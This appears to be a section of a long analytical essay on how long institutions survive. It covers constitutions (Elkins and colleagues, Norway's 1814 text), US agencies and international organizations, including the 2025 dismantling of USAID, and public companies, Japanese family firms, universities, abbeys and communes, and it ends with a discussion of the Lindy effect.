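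The risk of replacement seems to rise at first and then fall. The 2007 paper has two peaks, at about ages ten and 35, and constitutions become noticeably safer only as they approach 50. With the book's revised estimates there is a single peak. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins puts it at age fifteen, with about 27 endings per 1,000 constitutions a year, falling to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. (The title refers to Norwegian divorce rates, which have a similar shape but peak in the sixth year.)

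The pattern of risk by age is more reliable than those rates. Even if 27 in every 1,000 constitutions ended each year, about 60% would still be in force after nineteen years. A median lifespan of nineteen years would require about 36 in every 1,000 to end each year. The later fall in risk doesn't prove that constitutions become more durable with age, because those that reach 50 are mostly in stable countries.

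In the 2007 paper, constitutions last an average of 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, later calculated a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. He used observed lifespans, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the prediction of nineteen years, but it confirms that a worldwide average is a poor guide to how long constitutions last in rich democracies. Constitutions don't appear to have become more durable over time. After adjusting for other differences, those written after 1945 were about 1.7 times as likely to end in a given year as those written before 1919.

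### Crises

Elkins and colleagues explain how long constitutions last by the choices of presidents, monarchs and other leaders. A war or an uprising gives a leader a reason to exceed the constitution's limits. The leader can then obey those limits, amend the constitution, or discard it. The choice depends on whether other politicians and citizens would resist, and on how hard the constitution is to amend.

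Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from reelection in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits, but they amended their constitutions and ran again. All three constitutions survived, but without the limits that had blocked reelection.

To test the theory, Elkins and colleagues estimated how much each kind of event or rule changed the yearly risk, holding the others constant.

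| Event or rule | Risk of ending, compared with a similar constitution without it |
|---|---|
| A coup in the same year or the previous two | 2.2 times as high |
| Defeat in war | 1.5 times as high |
| One more new constitution in a neighboring country in the past five years | 12% higher |
| A lawful change of leader | 17% lower |
| A court that can review laws against the constitution | 43% lower |

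If the normal risk is 3.6% a year, about 90% of constitutions survive three ordinary years and about 78% survive the three years affected by a coup. More than half of constitutions survived major shocks such as wars and coups, and most survived even the worst of these. Territorial gains or losses and moves toward democracy had no clear effect.

### Flexibility, inclusion and detail

Ease of amendment mattered most. Elkins and colleagues estimated it from each constitution's amendment procedure rather than from the number of amendments passed, which also reflects political turbulence. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Those figures correspond to average yearly risks of ending of about 0.7% and 4%.

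This result follows partly from the definitions, since a country that rewrites its whole constitution through the amendment procedure counts as having kept it. South Korea has done this repeatedly. Countries with settled politics may also be more willing to adopt easy amendment procedures, so copying those procedures might not bring the same stability.

Courts can also adapt a constitution. The US Constitution is very hard to amend, but judges have kept it workable by reinterpreting it extensively. This may be why constitutions with judicial review lasted longer than those without it.

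The evidence on inclusion is more mixed. Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a vote is weak evidence that people accept the document. Elkins and colleagues had little direct information on who took part in drafting, so they used indirect measures. Constitutions written as a country was becoming more democratic lasted slightly longer, and those written under foreign occupation lasted about as long as others.

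*The Endurance of National Constitutions* finds that longer constitutions have been slightly more durable. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton had instead expected long constitutions to make too many specific commitments and break under pressure. The book lists detail, flexibility and inclusion as features that help constitutions last.

### Norway's constitution

Norway's constitution dates from May 1814 and is one of the oldest still in force. Parliament has amended it hundreds of times. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in parliament, but not a referendum or the approval of regional governments. Members must propose it during the first three years of a four-year parliamentary term and can vote on it only after the next election, so voters can first change who decides.

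Norway's 1814 constitution has survived largely by changing substantially. The original text barred Jews from the country and let the king choose his ministers. Parliament repealed the ban on Jews in 1851. In 1884 it forced the king to accept ministers it supported, though it didn't write that rule into the constitution until 2007. Other amendments gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1913 and added a chapter on human rights in 2014. The constitution also outlasted a union with Sweden, which ended in 1905, and a German occupation from 1940 to 1945.

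Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974, when it was a peaceful and prosperous democracy. A dataset records this as an ending, and records none for Norway, even though Sweden did not collapse.

Norway's procedure for amending its constitution is politically easy but slow. A proposal made just after an election has to wait about four years for the next one. This delay did little harm when social changes took a generation, but it could matter a lot if AI changed the work of government within one parliamentary term.

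### The limits of these records for modern states

Premodern states depended mainly on farming and were always at risk of conquest. Since 1945, conquest has permanently ended very few internationally recognized states. Most states that have disappeared since then, such as East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, merged with a neighbor or broke up. If annexation ended premodern states as often as the simulation of Old World states suggests, the premodern record will overstate the danger to modern states.

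Most modern states are also too young to show whether risk rises over two centuries. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and now has 193, many of which were colonies at the time of its founding. MOROS has grown since the 2023 study and now covers more than 440 states, up to 2021, but Kemp still regards it as provisional. He wants to separate real collapses from changes of ruling elite, and to record why each state ended.

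Studies of modern countries more often measure changes of regime. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in many countries the risk of change was high at first, then steady, then high again as governments lost legitimacy. More than 70% of these countries also scored badly on an index of state fragility. A country can survive several such changes, so these results can't be compared directly with those from MOROS.

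None of these datasets is good at identifying institutions that survive in name only. Elkins and colleagues end a constitution's life when a country formally suspends or replaces it, and concede that some continue on paper after they have stopped working. They count Mexico's 1917 constitution as surviving continuously, although it did not match how the country was really governed until the 1940s and brought real political competition only after amendments in the 1990s.

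The constitutional model also has no measure of technological change, although Elkins and colleagues expected such change to matter. They argued that a rigid constitution could work well while technology changed slowly but badly once the change sped up. They illustrated how constitutions become outdated with Germany's 1871 constitution, which devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railroads and the telegraph.

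With those limits, the records give a rough baseline for an ordinary decade. About 97% of states would survive the decade if they failed at the rate estimated for empires, compared with about 70% of constitutions if they failed at the rate implied by a median lifespan of nineteen years. The figure for constitutions would be much higher in a rich democracy with an easy amendment procedure, and lower in a country prone to coups.

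## How long government agencies and international organizations have lasted

Many political scientists used to believe that government agencies almost never close. They usually cited Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), which compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 148 were still there fifty years later. That implies each had about a third of a 1% chance of ending in a given year, roughly the rate estimated for empires.

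Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that comparing the agencies that existed on two dates misses every agency that opened after the first and closed before the second. He instead used an official directory, the *United States Government Manual*, to follow 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended (59%, although Lewis's text gives 62%). The 426 agencies existed for a total of about 6,500 agency-years, so the yearly risk of ending was about 3.9%, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. If that risk stayed constant, about two-thirds of agencies would survive a decade.

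The rates differ partly because Kaufman studied agencies that already existed in 1923, some of them more than a century old, while Lewis studied only new ones. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on, which is a broad definition. The risk for a typical established agency probably lies between the two rates.

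An agency's work usually continues after the agency closes. Lewis reports that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. The Bureau of Mines, which closed around the same time, was an exception and lost most of its functions along with its staff.

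### Why politicians close agencies

Lewis's main explanation is that opponents who failed to prevent an agency's creation try to close it when they gain power. The risk of closure was 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because the agency then had fewer defenders who could block its closure.

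The most exposed agencies were those that one party had created while it controlled both branches, once the other party controlled both. Lewis's estimates imply that such an agency's yearly risk was about 2.8 times what it would have been if its own party had still been in charge. (Lewis himself reports an increase of 236%, but his comparison is with divided government, and he appears to add effects that his model multiplies.)

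U.S. agencies closed about two and a half times as often during war, because presidents reorganized the government to fight. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, since only Congress can abolish them. Agencies big enough to have their own line in the budget were not clearly less likely to close than others.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to test the economist Anthony Downs's claim that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". They argue that politicians can't know in advance whether a new agency will bungle its work or defy them. Politicians learn mainly from scandals and failures, which are rare, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so it makes sense for them to wait before closing one.

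In the model, a politician keeps track of how much worse an agency has been than the average one:

S(t) = Z(t) − kt

Z(t) is the politician's total loss from the agency's failures and disobedience by age t, and k is the yearly loss from an average agency. S(t) = Z(t) − kt is the agency's excess loss compared with an average agency of the same age. The politician closes the agency when S(t) first passes a threshold, which is the loss from closing it plus a margin for the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose an average agency causes a loss of 2 points a year and the threshold is 14. If an agency has caused a loss of 25 points by age five, its excess is 15 and the politician closes it. With a loss of 20 points, its excess would be only 10 and it would survive for now.

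Carpenter and Lewis's model predicts that the risk of closure starts low, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls once the worst agencies have gone. In the data, the risk peaked five years after an agency began, which contradicts Downs and resembles the liability of adolescence. Agencies were also less likely to close when the budget deficit was high, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the initial cost of severance pay, relocation and concessions to an agency's supporters.

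In Britain, politics appears to explain agency closures better than learning from failure does. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, but agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others. If AI made an agency much less useful, the agency might therefore be most at risk when its opponents next won power, rather than when its performance first declined.

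### International organizations since 1815

International organizations last longer than government agencies, as one might expect, since no single government can close them. Still, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of the 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 had ended by 2015. About 22% of those 218 ended within a decade of their founding.

As with American agencies, the work often continued after an organization ended. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organizations, and another 40 merged with or joined others. Members dissolved 58 outright, 48 fell into disuse, and only four expired under their founding treaties.

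The number of endings varied greatly from decade to decade.

| Decade | Share of existing organizations that ended |
|---|---|
| 1900s | 4% |
| 1910s | 19% |
| 1920s | 18% |
| 1930s | 25% |
| 1940s | 29% |
| 1950s | 18% |
| 1960s | 16% |
| 1970s | 12% |
| 1980s | 5% |
| 1990s | 18% |
| 2000s | 8% |

The early percentages are based on small numbers, and the 19% in the 1910s was only eight organizations. But the peaks match the world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War, as well as regional upheavals. In the 1930s, 78% of Europe's regional organizations ended, and in the 1960s, during decolonization, 60% of Africa's did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organisations* concludes that outside shocks have been a leading immediate cause of endings since 1815.

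Most organizations survived even the worst of these shocks. Forty-seven existed at the start of World War I, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts the 16 that had ended by 1929 as casualties. Nine of the 12 European organizations ended, compared with four of the 25 global ones. Only two of the 19 technical organizations ended, while six of the ten economic ones did. Survivors averaged 14 members in 1914, twice as many as the casualties. Age made no difference, since the two groups averaged 23 and 22 years old.

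The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived the First World War and still exist. They set standards that every country needed and that gave the great powers little to fight over. The commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube were much more political, but they also survived. Their vessels and expertise would have been hard to replace, so the victors kept the commissions and changed their membership. Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey lost their seats on the Danube commission.

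### Members, purpose and staff

Organizations with more members were more likely to survive throughout the two centuries. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, each additional member was associated with about a 3% lower risk of dying, so an organization with thirty more members than another had about 60% less risk. She suggests that organizations with many different members have a broad niche and can stay useful to some members when others lose interest. However, successful organizations also attract members, so success may explain part of the link between membership and survival.

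The evidence that a broad purpose helps is weaker. General-purpose organizations had a lower risk of ending than economic ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, and technical organizations, many of which do a single narrow job, did at least as well after adjusting for other differences. A narrow purpose seems dangerous mainly when demand for the work can disappear. The Association of Tin Producing Countries, for example, closed in 2001 after 18 years.

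In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied how organizations are built. Of the 150 organizations in their sample, 36 had died, new organizations had replaced 16, and existing ones had absorbed 9. Counting all three outcomes as endings, median survival was about 65 years. If the risk were constant, each organization would have a little over a 1% chance of ending each year and about a 90% chance of surviving a decade.

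Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates in founding treaties had no detectable effect on how long international organizations lasted, although they had expected flexible organizations to last longest. This is surprising, because ease of amendment mattered most for national constitutions. The difference may arise because governments unhappy with an international organization can ignore it or set up a rival without changing its treaty. The study could also have missed a moderate effect, because only 36 of the organizations in it died.

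After 1945, organizations with more than 50 staff had about a ninth of the risk of dying that smaller ones had. In data going back to 1815, they had about a quarter of the risk. This may simply be because governments give more staff to the organizations they value. Most of the staff figures also come from an organization's last year on record, when a failing one might already have shrunk, but Debre and Dijkstra checked older yearbooks and found that few organizations had crossed the 50-person line in either direction.

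Large staffs can find new work and new money. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and UNESCO's officials led the effort to deal with the shortfall. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness, but its staff then helped give it a new role. Susan Strange's *Why do International Organisations Never Die?* is more critical, arguing that self-perpetuating bureaucracies survive through close ties with member governments.

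Strange's suspicion fits Gray's evidence that some organizations survive without functioning properly. About 52% of the international economic organizations in Gray's sample were alive and functioning, and only about 10% were essentially dead. The rest, which she calls zombies, would be recorded as survivors in a count of closures. Gray found that organizations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and let them make policy independently. A large staff may keep an organization open, but its usefulness seems to depend more on the staff's talent and independence.

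### The major organizations that died

The 218 endings include many small bodies of little importance. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) defines a major organization as one with at least 50 staff, at least half the world's states as members, or strong powers such as a court. By this definition, 10% of major organizations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. These rates leave out organizations that others replaced or absorbed.

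After correcting the data, Dijkstra and Debre listed 21 major organizations that had died since 1815, which would raise the 10% to about 14%. Even this list has doubtful entries. They note that the commission that protects the Moselle river from pollution still has a working secretariat in Trier. The European Atomic Energy Community also still exists in law and shares the European Union's institutions.

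| Main cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments wanted a more ambitious system after World War II | 6 | League of Nations |
| The leading member state declined | 3 | Warsaw Pact |
| The task was finished or the mandate expired | 3 | International Refugee Organization |
| A competing organization did similar work | 2 | Western European Union |
| Privatization | 2 | International Telecommunications Satellite Organization |
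| Conflict between members, war in the host country, or mismanagement | 3 | Arab Maghreb Union |
| Unknown | 2 | European Atomic Energy Community |

Technological change played a clear part in only a few of these cases. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which had 82 staff, closed in 1988 because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it. The satellite organization became a private company in 2001, leaving an oversight body with fewer than a dozen staff.

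Governments negotiated a replacement for the League of Nations partly because it had failed to prevent the Second World War. The Soviet Union and the United States were also more willing to join a new organization. The Soviet Union was hostile to the League, which had expelled it in 1939, and the United States had never joined. The League's officials could do little to resist, since most had left Geneva for Princeton, London and other cities during the war. About 200 of them later worked for the United Nations, which also took over the League's buildings and archives.

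The International Refugee Organization had almost 2,900 international staff in 1949, far more than the League of Nations, and it performed reasonably well, but it closed in 1952. Its refugee camps in Western Europe were of little use once most of the refugees had found homes, and the United States, which paid more than half the budget, wanted to end it. A large staff protects an organization much less when its main funder wants to close it.

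### USAID and the American withdrawals

Events in the United States since 2025 have tested how far the law can protect a public body. President John F. Kennedy created the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main foreign aid agency, by executive order in 1961, when Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress. Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1998. When Republicans took control of the presidency and both houses of Congress in January 2025, USAID was in the most dangerous position in Lewis's model, but it had statutory protection.

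The statute did not keep USAID operating. President Donald Trump froze most foreign aid on his first day in office, and his administration soon moved to put most of the agency's staff on leave. One judge delayed the leave by two weeks. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the administration had canceled 83% of USAID's programs. Another judge ruled that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. The courts were more effective at protecting past commitments, and made the government pay contractors for completed work.

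The State Department took over USAID's remaining programs on July 1, 2025. Later that year it began replacing some of the agency's health work with agreements made directly with recipient governments, starting with Kenya. Congress did not repeal the 1998 law that year, so USAID still legally existed after losing nearly all its staff and functions, an extreme form of hollow survival. Unlike in a typical agency closure, most of the programs ended instead of moving elsewhere.

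Notice periods gave international organizations more protection, but only when politics changed before the notice ran out. The United States must give a year's notice to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). Trump's first administration gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden reversed the decision in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump ordered another withdrawal on January 20, 2025, which took effect a year later. Congress had approved membership in 1948 on the condition that the country also pay what it owed before leaving, but it left with about $260 million in dues unpaid. In January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system.

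International organizations have rarely died because one country left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied data on 532 organizations up to 2014 in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* They found that a single withdrawal had no clear effect on an organization's risk of death, while the departure of about a third of its members roughly tripled that risk. In 40% of cases, the country that left later rejoined. The United States has left UNESCO twice and returned both times, and its third withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

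Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organizations were less likely to die after the most powerful country in a region left, perhaps because the shock led to reforms. This result is fragile because it rests on only 39 organization-years with such departures. None of the organizations died in the same year, but only 0.7% of organizations die in an average year, so one would expect about 0.3 deaths among 39 even if the departures had no protective effect. Only two of the organizations died later.

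The WHO has survived the American exit so far, but it cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. It is still far larger than the organizations that usually shut down. Smaller bodies among the 66 have fewer resources to absorb such a loss, and the historical data include no case of a leading funder leaving so many organizations at once.

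## How long companies, universities and religious bodies have lasted

Public companies disappear faster than government agencies or international organizations, often because another company buys them. Universities, monasteries and some family firms have lasted for centuries, but the famous examples are a small share of all those founded, and popular accounts rarely count the ones that closed.

### Public companies

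*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets at some time between 1950 and 2009. It estimated that half of any group of companies disappears from the records within about ten years. This is a yearly risk of nearly 7%, compared with about 4% for the new American agencies that Lewis studied.

A company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age, and the pattern was similar across industries. Slightly fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than if the risk had been constant. This fits the "liability of adolescence", the idea that the risk of failure is low just after founding and peaks later. Companies that started out larger lasted longer.

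Age here means the time since a company first reported sales in the database, not since its founding. A brewery that opened in 1900 and first sold shares to the public in 1960 would have an age of zero in 1960. The data therefore leave out the early years of many businesses, when the liability of newness should be strongest.

The estimate also depends on how researchers treat companies whose lifespans extend beyond the study period. Daepp and colleagues found a half-life of seven years when they used only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period. Including the nearly 6,900 companies that already existed in 1950 or still existed in 2009 raised it to between 10.5 and 12 years. The early records also have a survivorship problem, since almost no company in them disappears before 1970, but starting the analysis in 1975 changed the half-life by less than two years.

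In this study a company dies when it stops reporting sales. A merger counts as a death because the buyer then reports the combined sales, and the acquired business vanishes from the records. With a half-life of ten years and the study's mix of causes, a hundred companies would fare roughly like this over a decade:

| Outcome after ten years | Companies |
|---|---|
| Still reporting sales | 50 |
| Merged or acquired | 23 |
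| No longer listed | 8 |
| Bankrupt or liquidated | 4 |
| Taken private, or a similar change | 2 |
| Other causes | 14 |

(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Only four of the hundred clearly failed, though the "other" group may include more failures. An acquired company loses its independence, but its staff and products may carry on for decades, and buyers often want a company because it is doing well. The 50% figure is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a listed company will still be independent in ten years, but it is much too low as an estimate of the chance that someone will still be doing the company's work.

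Businesses in general don't seem to be dying faster than they used to. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) compares yearly groups of more than 500,000 start-ups, beginning in 1994, with businesses from 1947 to 1954, and finds that the earlier businesses died faster.

### Very old family firms in Japan

In 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries, including 3,146 in Japan. Daepp and colleagues recognized that such firms might conflict with their results. They calculated that if 100 million companies each had a 10% risk of disappearing every year, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two centuries.

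That calculation is too pessimistic even on their own evidence, because its 10% annual risk matches the seven-year half-life, an estimate that excluded lifespans that had not yet ended. With a half-life of ten years, the number of survivors halves ten times in a century, so about one company in a thousand would reach age 100 and one in a million would reach 200. Out of 100 million companies, about 98,000 would survive one century and 95 would survive two.

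Even so, Japan alone has more than thirty times that many 200-year-old firms, and its population in 1800 was only about 30 million. Its old firms can't have faced the risks of a modern public company throughout their history. One likely reason is that most are small and private. Nobody can take over a family inn by buying its shares on a stock exchange, so takeover, the most common way for public companies to end, hardly applies to them.

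These firms show that a business can survive the fall of a government, industrialization and defeat in a world war, but not why they survived. Writers often credit family ownership, caution about debt, or loyalty to a single craft, but many firms that closed probably had the same features. If 99% of Japanese businesses in 1800 were family firms, and family ownership made no difference to survival, about 99% of the survivors would still be family firms.

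Adoption is a more promising explanation. Japanese business families have often adopted a capable adult, usually a son-in-law, to take over when no son was suitable. Many family firms elsewhere end because they have no suitable heir. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know how often the firms that failed also adopted successors, but few records of those firms exist.

How long a company has lasted depends on what counts as its end. The most famous example is Kongo Gumi, a builder of Buddhist temples that traced its founding to AD 578. It went into liquidation in 2006, and the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets. A subsidiary still builds temples under the old name, so a customer who wants a temple repaired might see no difference. But by the standard that Daepp and colleagues apply to public companies, Kongo Gumi ended in 2006, after 1,428 years.

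### Why universities have lasted

Universities are the usual example of a long-lasting organizational form. Cutler and Glaeser (2026), in *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millenium*, trace this longevity to universities' origins as teachers' guilds, associations in which the members of a trade controlled who could practice it. Teachers ran the early university in Paris this way, but students ran the one in Bologna.

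Universities still give their faculty unusual freedom. Cutler and Glaeser say this freedom attracts people who care about knowledge, some of whom act like entrepreneurs and start new subjects and kinds of work, which philanthropists help pay for. Universities have therefore been able to change what they produce in ways that firms rarely manage. Munger (2026), in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, reports that Cutler and Glaeser call this "survival through reinvention" and expect it to continue. He adds that Oxford still teaches but has very little in common with the medieval university.

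Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, thought that faculty freedom had the opposite effect. In a 1980 lecture, printed in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Bulletin Spring‧Summer 1981*, he said that many university reforms of the 1960s and 1970s had failed because professors, students, employers and funders could each block a change. At Berkeley, the philosopher Joseph Tussman set up an experimental college where students studied a few historical periods in depth. Students demanded other periods, and professors began to withdraw when they found how much new reading they had to do. Kerr concluded that academic reforms succeed only if faculty are already comfortable with them, as when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited undergraduates to help with laboratory research.

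Both accounts could be right, because adding something to a university is much easier than reforming what it already does. Historians have to change little when a chemistry department opens, but every department has a reason to block a new curriculum that applies to all of them. If this explanation is right, universities should cope well when change calls for new subjects, but badly when it requires everyone to teach or examine differently.

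Germany's experience in the 1800s fits this fairly well. *Universities*, an encyclopedia entry on the period, reports that student numbers grew fivefold between the mid-1860s and 1914, to 61,000. Arts and science students came to outnumber law students, and the number of theology students fell to half its 1830 level. The old universities changed a great deal, but newer, separate technical colleges took on much of the new training in engineering. These colleges had 17,000 students by 1903 and could not award doctorates until Emperor William II intervened in 1899.

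Critics have also questioned how much power faculty have. In *News*, the law blogger profmadison calls Cutler and Glaeser's perspective US-centric and quotes the legal scholars Daniel Hemel and David Pozen, who note that outside trustees hold final authority at nearly all American universities. *An Academic Question* argues that tenure and faculty governance became prominent in the United States only once research was a main function of its universities. By then Harvard, which dates from 1636, had lasted more than two centuries without them. Universities can evidently survive for a long time with little faculty autonomy, though it may help them reinvent themselves.

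### University closures

Many universities have closed. *University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800* (Hotson, 2017) reports that about 50 had opened in Europe by 1400 and that only 32 of them were still active. Some lasted only a few years. For example, students who left Bologna started a university in Vicenza in 1204, and it closed in 1209.

The worst period for universities came after the French Revolution. Europe had 143 active universities in 1790 and 83 in 1815, a net loss of about 2% a year. France abolished its medieval faculties, and 18 of Germany's 35 universities disappeared. Spain closed others between 1807 and 1845, until ten remained. Most of these universities closed because governments shut them, often within a few years of taking control of the territory, and not because they slowly lost their students to something better.

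Parts of a university could outlast the university itself. *List: 18th Century German Universities* records that when one Catholic university lost its status after 1801, theology and philosophy continued in a lesser school called a lyceum. The medical faculty became a school of surgery, and the law faculty closed.

American colleges also had a reputation for failure. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that only one in five of those created before the Civil War survived. He blamed rivalry between religious denominations and between towns, which had scattered tiny, poor colleges across the country. Later historians, notably Colin Burke, have argued that this figure greatly exaggerates the failures, because older lists included colleges that obtained a charter but never taught anyone. Whatever the true rate, belonging to a well-known type of institution did not protect colleges with few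 students and little money.

### Kerr's count

The best-known statistic about how long universities last comes from Kerr. In a 1980 lecture, he said he had counted the institutions that were at least as old as the Lutheran Church and still existed in recognizable form. He found seventy universities but only a handful of other bodies, among them the Catholic and Lutheran churches, Venice's city council, and the Icelandic and Manx parliaments. Later versions of the statistic give different totals. Kerr's book *The Uses of the University* gives about 85 institutions, seventy of them universities, while Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* gives 75, sixty of them universities.

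The figure of seventy surviving universities is hard to reconcile with the record of foundings. Hotson's figures imply that Europe had at most 66 active universities in 1500, even if none had closed in the previous century. Another 28 opened between 1500 and 1550. If these were evenly spread, about 11 opened by 1520, bringing the total to at most about 77. For seventy of those to have lasted until Kerr's time, about nine in ten would have had to survive for more than 450 years, through the Napoleonic closures.

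Kerr can only have reached seventy universities by counting some that closed and were later revived. Paris, Leuven and Cologne all had universities before 1500, and all three closed in the 1790s. Higher education returned to Paris under Napoleon and to Leuven in 1817, but Cologne had no university again until 1919. Kerr's standard of "recognizable form" allows such gaps, but people who repeat his figure often take it to mean unbroken survival. The rest of his list also includes an interrupted institution, Iceland's parliament, which did not exist between 1800 and the 1840s.

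Kerr also counted each university separately but the Catholic Church only once. If he had counted each diocese, monastery and parish, religious bodies would have far outnumbered universities. Many other kinds of institution, such as hospitals, schools and London's trade guilds, would have too if he had searched for them as carefully. His count shows that dozens of universities are very old, but it can't be used to estimate a university's chance of survival because it leaves out the ones that closed.

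Most universities today are also too young to have faced anything like the years around 1800. According to Times Higher Education's *As history shows, universities must adapt to a changing world*, the number of students worldwide rose from about 13 million in 1960 to more than 260 million. A university that opened in 1970 has the same organizational form as Bologna but has operated only during a period of enormous growth in demand.

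### Charities, abbeys and communes

Studies that include failed organizations are more informative, and several exist for voluntary and religious bodies. In 1994 Wolfgang Bielefeld published a study of nonprofits in the Minneapolis–St Paul area during the 1980s. Those that closed tended to be younger and smaller than the survivors, and to have fewer sources of income. Mark Hager and colleagues later asked people from closed nonprofits in the same area the reason for the closure, and some said the organization had finished its work.

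Abbeys have lasted much longer. In a 2010 paper, Katja Rost and colleagues studied all the Benedictine abbeys known to have existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, and found that they had lasted nearly 500 years on average. Only about a quarter closed because of mismanagement or misconduct by abbots and monks. Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' internal controls. Monks elect their abbot and vote on major decisions, newcomers go through a long trial period, and visitors from other abbeys inspect the house.

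The study avoids survivorship bias by including abbeys that closed, but it can't show that these controls made the abbeys last longer. All the abbeys followed the Rule of St Benedict, so those that survived and those that closed were run in much the same way. A better test would compare them with religious houses in the same region that followed different rules.

The risk of closure also varied over time, which the average doesn't show. Bavaria closed nearly all of its abbeys in 1802 and 1803, when its rulers wanted the abbeys' land and buildings. A mean life of 500 years suggests a risk of about 0.2% a year, so an observer in 1795 might have expected roughly 2% of abbeys to close in the next decade.

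Communes have been much shorter-lived. Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, most of them from the 1800s, and found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. The average yearly risk of dissolving was therefore about 5% for religious communes and 13% for secular ones.

In 2003 Sosis and Eric Bressler tested one possible reason, using records of 83 communes. Many communes required members to make sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. In theory, such demands keep out people who want the benefits of communal life without contributing. Communes that demanded more lasted longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular. Strict rules may help only when members believe the rules are sacred. Alternatively, deeply committed people may both accept strict rules and stay together for other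 reasons.

### Which features help

Size is the best-supported predictor of how long an organization lasts, because researchers have compared large and small organizations in samples that include those that failed. Larger public companies, nonprofits and international organizations all tended to last longer. But wealth did not protect the Bavarian abbeys, and it may have made them more tempting to close. Money seems to help an organization survive ordinary trouble, such as a bad year or a lost donor, but it doesn't seem to protect an organization from a government that wants to take its money.

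Several long-lived institutions also choose their members carefully. Abbeys test their novices, professors choose their colleagues, and Japanese business families adopt their heirs. The evidence that this helps institutions last is weaker, since only the commune study compares more and less demanding groups, and it found a benefit only among religious ones.

Self-government is an even more doubtful explanation for longevity. It is common among famous survivors, but the universities at Vicenza and Paris were also self-governing, and they closed. Tradition and resistance to change are the features most likely to reflect survivorship bias. Any organization that has lasted 500 years will have acquired traditions, and equally traditional organizations that closed in 1803 have no one left to describe theirs.

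Universities have been more likely than most companies to return after closing. Cologne's university closed in 1798, and the city's citizens could open a new one in 1919 because other cities still had universities to copy and people still wanted degrees. A local organization can come back after a very long gap if organizations of the same kind have survived elsewhere. A return would be much less likely after a shock that made people everywhere stop wanting what those organizations provide.

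## Does age predict survival? Testing the Lindy effect

Although some universities, abbeys and family firms have survived for centuries, only some groups of institutions show the Lindy effect, the tendency of the oldest to last longest. We therefore can't assume that ranking courts, churches and companies by age would even roughly rank their chances of surviving AI. In the groups that do show the effect, the main reason seems to be that fragile members closed early, rather than that the others grew stronger.

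### From comedians to institutions

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where people in show business met to discuss recent successes and failures. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the idea to a 1964 article by the journalist Albert Goldman, who reported a belief that television comedians lasted longer if they held back some of their material. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in 1982 for nearly the opposite claim. He wrote that however much work a person has produced so far, "it will on the average continue for an equal additional amount", so a poet with ten published books would, on average, publish ten more.

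In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, the writer Nassim Taleb extended the claim to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as books and technologies. If a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten of those, he then expects fifty more. (He also says that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", but in his own example each year adds only one.)

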